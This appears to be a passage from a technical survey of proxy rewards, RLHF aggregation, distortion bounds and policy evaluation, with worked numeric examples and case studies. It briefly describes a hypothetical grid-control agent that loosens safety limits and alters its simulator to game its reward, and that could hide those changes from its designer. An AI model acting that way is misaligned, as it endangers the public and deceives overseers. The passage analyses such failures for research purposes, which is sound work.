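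They define catastrophe using two reference points. The contemporary value is the highest expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For the grid, this is roughly the value of current practice, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get any change to the software accepted. The primordial value is the expected true reward when an agent fully understands the environment and maximises the best reward function someone could choose knowing nothing about the designer's wishes.

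Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be much lower. An untrained robot would fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The researchers call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold v, set between the two values. The threshold must be at least b, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal gets.

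Their first theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × [v × log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The information is the number of bits the proxy conveys about the true reward. In this formula, p is attainability, the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The theorem uses the outcome with the highest p.

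If v is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the part in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. The total then depends on attainability:

| Attainability | Information needed | Equivalent storage |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

The division by p is there because the designer fixes the reward without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the designer needs a reward that identifies good outcomes for about a million different situations.

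A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit about their preferences. At an attainability of one in a million, a developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but feasible. At one in a trillion, everyone alive would have to make nearly 300 comparisons. Other kinds of data, such as written principles, could convey more at a time, but only the information about what the designer wants would count.

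Attainability matters more than any other number in the formula. Lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracketed term only from 2.3 bits to about 9. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula measures the information needed to find some good outcome, not to describe it in full. For the bracketed term to reach a terabyte with v at 0.5, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The paper doesn't show that good outcomes are that rare, so the case for catastrophe depends mainly on low attainability.

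### Do the assumptions hold?

The first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the reward of another, even if the two differ by only a single line in a log. Real preferences aren't like this, and a second theorem allows for some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the attainability of a group.

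Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes may not help much. If an agent's actions have deterministic results and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, the group is no more attainable than any of its members. But suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in a separate one-in-a-million set of environments. The group's attainability is then one in a thousand, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a huge number of outcomes, and which of them are possible depends on the weather, demand and other conditions. A group like this could therefore be far more attainable than its members.

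Such a group is hard to describe correctly, though. In the paper's example, the reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator. This reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout, so outcomes with few outages aren't all equally good. The bound is also only a minimum, so a reward can convey that much information and still lead to catastrophe.

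The gap between the primordial and contemporary values is another important assumption. Aouad and colleagues use a similar model, but in theirs a response chosen without any information about people's preferences is as good on average as one from the reference policy, so optimising an uninformative reward neither helps nor harms on average. Their assumption is more plausible for a single chatbot reply than for an agent that controls an electricity grid.

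The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its proxy and knows its environment. A bounded-optimal agent on a machine with limited computing power might be unable to reach any of the dangerous outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy systems with fixed parameters, and that these systems don't explicitly maximise a reward in use. Some researchers worry that such systems might still behave as if they did, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they would.

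In the resource model of omitted attributes, losses could grow without limit because some attributes had very low floors. Here, no outcome is worth less than −1, and the danger comes from having too little information to choose a good outcome.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent starts from a random mixture of the best policies that need no information, and loses reward for moving away from it, as measured by KL divergence. The optimisation pressure is set by a number λ. When λ is zero, the agent keeps to the mixture, and as λ rises, it gives more weight to the proxy. For any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy conveys no more than that amount and lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some positive λ.

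The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. At zero pressure, the expected true reward then rises at a rate of

η × the average variance in true value among the starting policies

This rate is positive as long as some starting policies turn out better than others, so a small enough amount of optimisation pressure must help.

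The gain can be tiny. If the agent starts with an equal chance of following a policy worth 0.4 or one worth 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η at 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to the expected true reward.

Goldilocks' Law proves that a useful level of restraint exists, but it doesn't show how to find it. It also covers a specially constructed proxy whose errors are unrelated to the true reward. A designer whose proxy is learned from clicks or ratings can't assume that its errors are unrelated too. If the proxy rewards flattery in every conversation, even light optimisation could make the agent worse.

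In the experiments, the best-of-n curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little true reward. But a designer can find the peak only by measuring the true reward or by assuming that an earlier curve still applies. The sudden drops in the traffic and pandemic tasks show how that assumption can fail.

### Learning preferences during use

The designer needs much of this information because the reward is fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep updating the reward. The designer could give feedback after seeing what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what the designer wants from its surroundings.

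Their simplest example shows how much this might save. Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and one in 100 is worth 1. With an attainability of one in a million and a threshold of 0.5, a reward fixed in advance needs at least 2.3 million bits. Now suppose the agent first finds out which outcomes it can reach, then describes them to the designer one at a time, so the designer doesn't have to plan for situations that don't arise. After 69 yes-or-no answers, the agent has a better than even chance of having found a good outcome.

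This calculation assumes that the designer can recognise a good outcome from its description, and that the agent describes it accurately. An agent rewarded for approval could gain by omitting the loosened safety limits from its description. Asking first doesn't help with consequences that neither the designer nor the agent foresees, and feedback that arrives after an irreversible action is too late. The paper leaves open when continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

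Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a simpler approach, in which developers train a new reward model on fresh comparisons after each round of training. By their formula, dividing a distance d into k equal rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain from a single round peaks at about 1.8, when d is about 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gain to about 4.3. This is an extrapolation, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula also can't hold for very short rounds.

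### What restraint costs

Limiting optimisation can also prevent an agent from doing things that people badly want. Rewarding outcomes is attractive partly because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the reference policy may almost never propose a useful discovery of this kind. If it would propose a certain treatment once in a billion attempts, proposing it every time requires a KL divergence of 20.7. Under a limit of 6.25, the peak in the best-of-n example, the agent could propose it only about a third of the time, even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

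Whether restraining an agent is worth the lost benefit depends on how likely the unrestrained agent is to do serious harm. Suppose a restrained agent reliably improves welfare by 3 points, while an unrestrained one improves it by 10 if it succeeds and lowers it by 100 if it fails. The restrained agent has the higher expected welfare if the chance of failure is above about 6.4%. If failure lowered welfare by 10 points instead of 100, the chance of failure would have to exceed 35%.

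## One policy for people who want different things

Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from a faulty reward, but it doesn't settle whose wishes the reward should represent. RLHF usually fits one reward to comparisons from many people, who often disagree.

### How one reward settles disagreements

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the disagreements are real, fitting the reward amounts to holding a vote under the Borda rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random candidate response to the same prompt.

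Suppose there is unlimited data and each response can have any score. The best-fitting scores then correctly predict how often each response wins against a random candidate. The predicted win rate rises with a response's score, so responses that win more often have higher scores. Without a KL limit, training then moves all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also points out.

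In the recommender example, policies A to E give group 1 a welfare of 2, 5, 8, 7 and 0, and group 2 a welfare of 2, 5, −2, 5 and −8. If users compare the policies in pairs and nearly always choose the one that is better for them, splitting evenly on ties, D wins about 81% of its comparisons, B 69%, C 63%, A 38% and E almost none. Mean welfare ranks the policies in the same order, so RLHF would pick the best policy, D.

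But these comparisons hardly show how much people prefer one policy to another. If C lowered group 2's welfare to −200 instead of −2, it would still win half of its comparisons because group 1 likes it best. It would then rank above A despite a mean welfare of −96.

The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage.

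The scores also depend on which candidates people compare, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the recommender's list includes two near-copies of D. Against each copy, C wins half of its comparisons and B wins a quarter, which brings C's overall win rate to 58% and B's to 54%. The system still picks D if there is no cap on complaints. But under a cap of 4, which rules out D and its copies, adding the copies makes the system pick C instead of B. Mean welfare falls from 5 to 3, although nobody's preferences have changed.

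### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose when people disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also treats average utility as the target for a reward model. In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the largest possible value of

(best average utility within the KL limit) / (average utility the method achieves)

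with unlimited data, over all populations, reference policies and KL limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the average utility available.

The results depend on β, which sets how reliably people's choices reflect differences in utility. A user prefers response x to response y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

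where u is the user's utility. If β is 4.6, the user picks the best possible response over the worst 99% of the time, but picks a response that is better by 0.1 only 61% of the time. This inconsistency is useful because it shows how strong people's preferences are. As β rises, even weak preferences produce nearly certain choices, and the comparisons carry less information about strength.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

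(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The result assumes that there are many possible responses and that each user makes one comparison. If users make several, it still covers any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response.

They show that RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, but their upper bound grows with the square of β. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper bound to exactly twice the best possible guarantee, using a model in which voters rank all the candidates.

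| β | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 4.6, and suppose that 18.7% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from all the others. The remaining 81.3% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The average utility of a is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for any other response. But the small group's strong preference for a balances the large group's weak preference against it, so a wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. No method can therefore identify a from the comparisons. With many responses, a method will probably choose a different one and get less than half of a's average utility.

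### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback compares policies directly instead of fitting a reward. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy within the KL limit and try to produce the response that a random user prefers. It looks for an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every policy within the limit.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. Write W for average utility. If β is 4.6, the share of users who prefer policy x to policy y is at most

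0.5 + 1.15 × W(x) − 0.49 × W(y)

Let x be the equilibrium policy and y the best policy within the limit. At least half of the comparisons favor x, so 1.15 × W(x) must be at least 0.49 × W(y). The best policy's average utility is therefore at most about 2.3 times the equilibrium policy's.

A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result in some cases. Suppose group 1 makes up 51% of the recommender's users, and users nearly always choose the policy that is better for them. C then wins 51% of its comparisons with A, B and D, and nearly all of those with E, so Nash learning picks C, with a mean welfare of about 3.1. RLHF still picks D, with a mean welfare of about 6.0.

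With noisier choices, Nash learning picks D too. Rescale welfare so that −8 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1, and let β be 4.6. Group 1 gains little from C, so it picks C over D only 57% of the time, while group 2 loses a lot from C and picks D 88% of the time. D is therefore chosen over C in 65% of comparisons.

### When the KL limit changes the choice

RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit puts the best response out of reach. In this example, adapted from Gölz and colleagues' proof, β is 4.6 and there are three responses:

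| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (96%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (4%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Without a KL limit, RLHF picks c, which is by far the best response on average. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives c and splits the rest of its probability equally between a and b. The KL limit is log 2, or about 0.69, which is just enough to move nearly all the probability to either a or b. If c starts with a small enough probability, no policy within the limit can give it often. RLHF then picks b, although the best choice is a, which has almost five times the average utility of b and wins 69% of their direct comparisons.

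This happens because the comparison data contain very few of those direct comparisons. Suppose c appears among the candidates 100 times as often as a or b, so people nearly always compare a and b with c. Both usually lose, but b beats c 4.9% of the time because the minority strongly prefers it. Candidate a beats c only 4.4% of the time, since the minority is indifferent between them and the majority nearly always picks c. In total, b wins 5.2% of its comparisons and a wins 5.0%, so b gets the higher reward. RLHF uses up its KL limit on moving to b, and the best policy has 4.8 times the average utility of the RLHF policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with β in similar examples.

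Without the limit, RLHF has to get only the top response right, so errors further down the ranking don't matter until the limit makes the choice depend on them. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares only policies within the limit, so it uses the direct comparisons between a and b and picks a.

The example is extreme. If people compared responses drawn from the reference policy, they would mostly compare a with b, and a would get the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case. The example also requires the probability of c to be extraordinarily small. Even if the reference policy gave c once in a billion responses, RLHF would raise c's probability to only about 4%, and the best policy would have only about 1.4 times RLHF's average utility.

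Still, the compared responses may not come from the reference policy, for example if a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting scores to users' comparisons, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

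### What average utility hides

With no KL limit, always giving c maximizes average utility, but 4% of users get nothing from it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population well.

The ratio can also mislead about the size of a loss. In the three-response example, adding 1 to every utility would leave the comparison data unchanged but lower the ratio between a and b from 4.8 to 1.15. Another limitation is that the ratio compares a method only with policies inside the KL limit. If the limit is zero, every method returns the reference policy and has a distortion of 1, however bad that policy is. In the three-premise argument, this loss is part of κ.

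*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Nash learning to groups, which may overlap. The method keeps a separate policy for each group and gives each user a blend of the policies for their groups. As data accumulate, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the system to always give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

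They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured welfare with ratings they had set aside. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
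| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee study, training one policy for everyone raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. By this measure, the worst-served group did better when the system chose coffees at random.

The studies are exploratory. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a sample of the data, and a language model playing different personas rated the answers. Serving each group differently also works only if people can receive different responses. A kidney can go to only one patient, and a personalised chatbot still affects people who never use it, such as a friend the user is quarrelling with.

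### Welfare floors

When one policy has to serve everyone, a designer can guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly choose between two options. Each option has a list of features, and each person gives every feature a weight. A policy's impact on a feature is how much more or less of it the policy delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. A person's welfare is the sum of these impacts, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

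Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, and welfare is a weighted sum of impacts. Maximising mean welfare with a floor for each person is therefore a linear problem, which standard methods can solve. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this problem harm-bounded alignment. Each floor has a Lagrange multiplier, which can be positive only if the floor binds.

Suppose an assistant serves two groups of equal size and must choose between answers X and Y for two equally common kinds of request. For the first kind, X is worth 8 more than Y to group 1 but 6 less to group 2. For the second kind, X is worth 2 more to both groups. Mean welfare is highest if the assistant always gives X. Compared with choosing by coin toss, group 1 then gains 2.5 per request on average and group 2 loses 1, for a mean gain of 0.75.

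With a floor of zero for both groups, the assistant has to answer a third of the first kind of request with Y. Group 2's gain is then zero, group 1's falls to 1.17 and the mean falls to 0.58. The multiplier on group 2's floor is 1/6, so raising that floor slightly would lower mean welfare by a sixth of the increase. Group 1 is above its floor, so its multiplier is zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the floors work by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below them. Here, group 2's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At that weight, X and Y are equally good answers to the first kind of request, so the assistant can mix them.

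The researchers applied the method to 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot responses. Both maximising mean welfare and RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Welfare floors kept everyone at or above the chosen minimum, but mean welfare fell further as the floors became stricter. This loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding.

A coin toss is a low standard for a service that already works reasonably well. A designer could instead use the maximin rule, which sets the highest floor that everyone can share. Both floors apply to welfare as the model estimates it. The model correctly predicted 74.5% of the chatbot choices held back for testing, so some people could fall below their floor without the designer knowing. Neither floor covers people whose preferences are not in the data.

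### Rare cases, shared scales and stated choices

The worst cases behind these guarantees may be rare. When Brodkey and colleagues set β to 4, their guarantee allowed each group a distortion of up to 2.07, even with unlimited data. The worst-served group's distortion averaged only 1.09 for coffees and 1.06 for answers.

Losses on real preferences can still be substantial. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a rule that settles each question as a randomly chosen person would. In their model, RLHF becomes this rule if people's choices contain no noise and everyone contributes equally to the data. Compared with the policy that maximises mean welfare, the rule lost 15.7% of the available welfare on kidney allocation, 26.0% on chatbot responses, 31.0% on food donations and 41.8% on trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should spare. In theory, it would lose almost all of the available welfare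 in some populations.

Another objection is that average utility makes sense only if one person's utility is comparable with another's. Gölz and colleagues put everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same β. But a person who chooses consistently may have a lot at stake or may just be decisive, and we can't tell which from the comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people can gain influence over RLHF by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Counting only which option each person prefers removes this incentive, but it ignores differences in how much people have at stake. The scale matters less when people agree, because if everyone prefers the same option, rescaling their utilities can't change which option is best.

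Even with a shared scale, people's choices may not show what is good for them. Participants in the kidney study chose between patients fairly consistently, giving a different answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again. But the welfare calculated from their choices measures how well the decisions match the participants' views, not how well the patients fare.

If all chatbot users prefer flattery, a method with a distortion of 1 will flatter everyone. Welfare floors based on the same comparisons would then count losing that flattery as a harm.

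## Measuring whether a learned policy helps people

People's choices show what they prefer, but finding out whether a policy helps them requires measuring their welfare. In the recommender example, a table listed each group's welfare under every policy. A real company would have to estimate those numbers, including those for policies it has never used.

### Outcomes that did not happen

Suppose a health programme phones some of its members and wants to know whether the calls help. Each member has two possible outcomes, one with a call and one without, and the programme sees only one of them. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, study how to choose a policy from such incomplete data. They define a policy's welfare as the average outcome across everyone, using the outcome with treatment for the people it treats and the outcome without treatment for the rest.

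Comparing members who got calls with members who didn't can mislead, because staff may have called the people who were struggling most. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning calls at random, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way. A company can also randomise whole policies, for example by applying policy C to some users and current practice to others. Randomising the calls themselves is more versatile, because analysts can use the data to evaluate any rule for deciding whom to call.

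### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates the welfare a new policy would produce, using records of decisions made under an old one. The simplest method keeps only the people for whom the new policy would have chosen the same action as the old one. It divides each of their outcomes by the probability that the old policy would choose that action, adds up the results and divides by the total number of people in the records.

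In this invented example, the old policy called each older member with 50% probability and each younger member with 20% probability. The new policy would call every older member and no younger ones. The outcome is a score from 0 to 10 for how well the member is doing three months later.

| Member | Age group | Chance of a call | Got a call | Outcome | New policy | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
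| Ana | Older | 50% | Yes | 8 | Call | 8 / 0.5 = 16 |
| Ben | Older | 50% | No | 4 | Call | 0 |
| Chloe | Younger | 20% | Yes | 7 | No call | 0 |
| Dev | Younger | 20% | No | 6 | No call | 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 |

The estimate is (16 + 7.5) / 4, or about 5.9. Ana counts twice because the old policy called only half of the people like her, so she also represents the half it didn't call.

Suppose Ben would have scored 6 with a call and Chloe 7 without one. The new policy's true welfare for these four people is then (8 + 6 + 7 + 6) / 4 = 6.75. The reweighted estimate equals this on average. For example, Ben had a 50% chance of a call, and a call would have added 6 / 0.5 = 12 to the sum, so his expected contribution is 6. But a single estimate can be far off. This one could have ranged from 0 to 11.1 depending on who got calls, even though the scale stops at 10. With thousands of people, most of this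 noise averages out.

Analysts can also reduce the noise by starting from a model's predictions and using reweighting only to correct the model's errors. If a model predicts 7 for older members with a call and 6 for younger members without a call, the estimate becomes 7.0. It would have stayed between 6 and 7.3 regardless of which members got the calls.

Reweighting has two main requirements. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the old policy's decisions were unrelated to how people would fare. If staff also called members who had sounded upset, and nobody recorded this, the weights would be wrong. They also assume that everyone had some minimum chance of being treated and of not being treated. A randomised trial meets both conditions by design, but the records of an ordinary system may not.

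The method fails when the new policy does something the old one never did. If the programme had never called younger members, its records wouldn't show how they fare after a call, no matter how many it collected under that policy, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

Rare actions are almost as difficult. The recommender's reference policy followed E on one day in 1,000, so each day on E gets a weight of 1,000. Over 1,000 days, there is about a 37% chance that E never comes up, and the estimate of its mean welfare would then be 0 instead of −4. Long conversations have a similar problem because the probabilities multiply. If the old policy made each of ten choices with probability 1/2, and the new policy would make all ten with certainty, the conversation gets a weight of 1,024.

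A simulator can run any policy, even one nobody has tried, but its results for untried actions depend on its designers' assumptions about how people respond. Simulation is more trustworthy for testing the evaluation methods themselves, because researchers know how each simulated person would fare under either action and can check a method's estimate against the right answer.

### Picking the policy with the highest estimate

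Kitagawa and Tetenov's method, empirical welfare maximisation, estimates the welfare of every policy in a chosen set and picks the one with the highest estimate. The set might contain every rule of the form "call members above a certain age".

The set of policies has to be limited because a very flexible policy can fit the noise in the data. If a policy could name individuals, the one with the highest estimated welfare in the four-person example would call Ana and Chloe and leave out Ben and Dev, because that is what happened. Its estimated welfare is 16.6, but its true welfare is only 6.25, lower than the age-based policy's.

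Estimated welfare is therefore a proxy reward, and the three-premise argument applies to it. Here ε is the largest estimation error for any policy in the set. A small set of simple policies keeps ε small but may leave out the policies that would help people most, which raises κ. The chosen policy's estimated welfare will also tend to be too high, because the policy with the highest estimate is often there partly by chance, so an unbiased estimate requires data that weren't used to choose the policy.

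Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, when the old policy's probabilities are known, the average shortfall from the best policy in the set shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the square root of the number of people in the data. Four times as much data halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate over the same broad range of populations. The guarantee assumes that the policy will apply to a population like the one in the data.

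The method maximises an average, but the analyst can choose what to average. A policymaker who dislikes inequality could average the square root of each person's income. An extra $44 then adds 2 points for someone with $100 and about 0.2 points for someone with $10,000.

### Why the chosen policy can overrun its budget

*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) considers programmes whose costs and benefits are both uncertain. For example, the cost of public health insurance is uncertain because eligible people may not sign up, and those who do need different amounts of care. The obvious approach is to pick the policy with the highest estimated benefit among those whose estimated cost fits the budget.

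This approach tends to select policies whose costs it has underestimated. Suppose the budget is $100 per person and ten policies would each really cost $102. Each estimate is equally likely to be $5 too high or $5 too low, so each policy has a 50% chance of looking affordable. If the errors are independent, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten looks affordable. Expensive policies also tend to have high estimated benefits, often because they cover more people, so the method is likely to pick one that wrongly looks affordable.

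More data makes the errors smaller, but it may not make overruns rare. The best affordable policy often uses the whole budget, so even a tiny error can make a policy that is slightly over budget look affordable. In one of Sun's examples, the chance of an overrun doesn't fall below about one half, however large the sample. Sun also proves that, over a broad enough range of populations, no method can guarantee both staying within budget and doing as well as the best affordable policy, even with very large samples.

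Sun therefore proposes two methods that each achieve one of these aims. The first accepts only policies whose estimated cost is well below the budget, with a larger margin where the estimate is less certain. The second allows overruns but subtracts a penalty for every dollar over the budget, like the penalty on excess complaints in the recommender example.

Sun tested the methods on data from 10,135 people in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which used a lottery to offer Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A policy set an income limit for each number of children in a household. It could cost no more per enrollee than the existing rule, which covered everyone with an income below 138% of the poverty level. The benefit was the increase in the share of people who said their health was good. Sun treated the full data as the whole population, so that the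 right answer was known, and drew 500 samples from it:

| Method | Samples with an overrun | Average benefit lost | Average cost compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken at face value | 35.4% | 6% | $3 below |
| Safety margin | 8% | 60% | $57 below |
| Charge for overruns | 79.6% | −2% | $105 above |

The lost benefit is measured against the best policy within the budget, so the negative figure means the third method did slightly better than that policy. Sun's table reports that the first method went over budget 35.4% of the time, but the text gives 19.4%. By either figure, the first method, which takes the estimates at face value, often went over budget.

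The safety margin was meant to keep overruns to 5% of samples. It gave up 60% of the health benefit available to people who needed insurance, and overruns still occurred in slightly more than 5% of samples. Applied to the full data, it cut the income limit for people without children far below the existing limit, which Sun attributes to the large variation in costs. The penalty for overruns was set so that the state would overspend by up to $60,000 for each additional person in good health. The resulting overrun of $105 is less than 2% of the roughly $6,000 that Medicaid spent on each adult enrollee in Oregon.

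### Capping the number of people harmed

A trial can't show exactly how many people a treatment makes worse off. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 30% recover without it. The treatment could help 30% of patients and harm nobody, or it could help 60% and harm the 30% who would have recovered anyway. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. The median rule that Cui and Han propose has the same problem because it depends on individual gains, which nobody observes. They therefore choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the possibilities that fit the data.

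Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method that caps the chance of harming the next person. They count someone as harmed if a treatment gives them a bad outcome when they would have had a good one without it. In a trial where everyone had an even chance of treatment, the method works like this:

1. Use part of the data to predict how people with given characteristics will do with and without treatment. Rank people by expected benefit divided by the highest possible chance of harm.
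2. Flag everyone in a separate part of the data who might be a case of harm, meaning treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good ones. To avoid too many false alarms, use only treated people where bad outcomes after treatment are the rarer of the two, and only untreated people elsewhere.
3. For a new person, count the flagged people who rank at least as high. Add 1 to this count, and divide by the number of people used in step 2 plus 1.
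4. Treat the new person if the result is no higher than the cap and the expected benefit is positive.

With 199 people in step 2 and a cap of 2.5%, the method treats a new person only if at most four flagged people rank at least as high as that person, since (4 + 1) / 200 is 2.5%. The flags include every real case of harm among the 199 people, along with many false alarms. A new person from the same population is no more likely than these people to both rank high and be harmed, so the chance that the method treats and harms that person is at most 2.5%.

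This guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, although fewer people usually benefit when they are. But it requires outcomes to be classed as either good or bad, so it ignores how severe a harm is. It also requires that the odds of treatment in the trial are known and that new people come from the same population. The cap applies to the population as a whole, so harm could be concentrated in one group unless the designer runs the method separately for each group. With data from outside a trial, the guarantee is only approximate and depends on a good model of either the outcomes or the odds of treatment.

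Jin and Egami tried the method on an experiment in which ChatGPT talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. In the treated group it argued against the theory, and in the control group it held a neutral conversation. They counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome. These are the estimates for 667 people whose data they had set aside, with a cap of 2.5%:

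| Policy | People treated | Good outcomes | Upper estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Jin and Egami's method | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |

Compared with treating everyone, the method produces about 13 fewer good outcomes and lowers the upper estimate of people harmed from about 26 to about 16. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to strengthen someone's false belief than to leave it alone. The harm estimates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the experiment can't confirm that the policy met its cap, and the evidence for that comes from the theorem.

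### Health-care costs as a measure of need

US health systems use algorithms to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a typical example, of a kind that affects millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. The constraint was the programme's limited number of places. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th for consideration.

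The cost of a patient's care is a reasonable sign of illness, but it also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Among those rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

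Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that they simulated the change by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

The algorithm could have predicted costs perfectly and still have passed over sicker patients, so better optimisation would not have helped. More places in the programme would have reduced the harm, but the same patients would still have been the last to be offered one. Measuring illness directly is a clear improvement, but it is still a proxy, because the sickest patients may not be the ones whose health would improve most with extra help. Finding out which patients would benefit most would require a trial of the programme.

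### Engagement on Twitter

Twitter's ranking algorithm selected posts that users were likely to engage with, for example by liking or replying to them. The constraint was that people read only a limited number of posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with users' judgements. They recruited about 800 users in early 2023 and collected the top posts in each person's feed and the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The users said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

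Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those among the latest posts, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts, which left them feeling worse about the other side.

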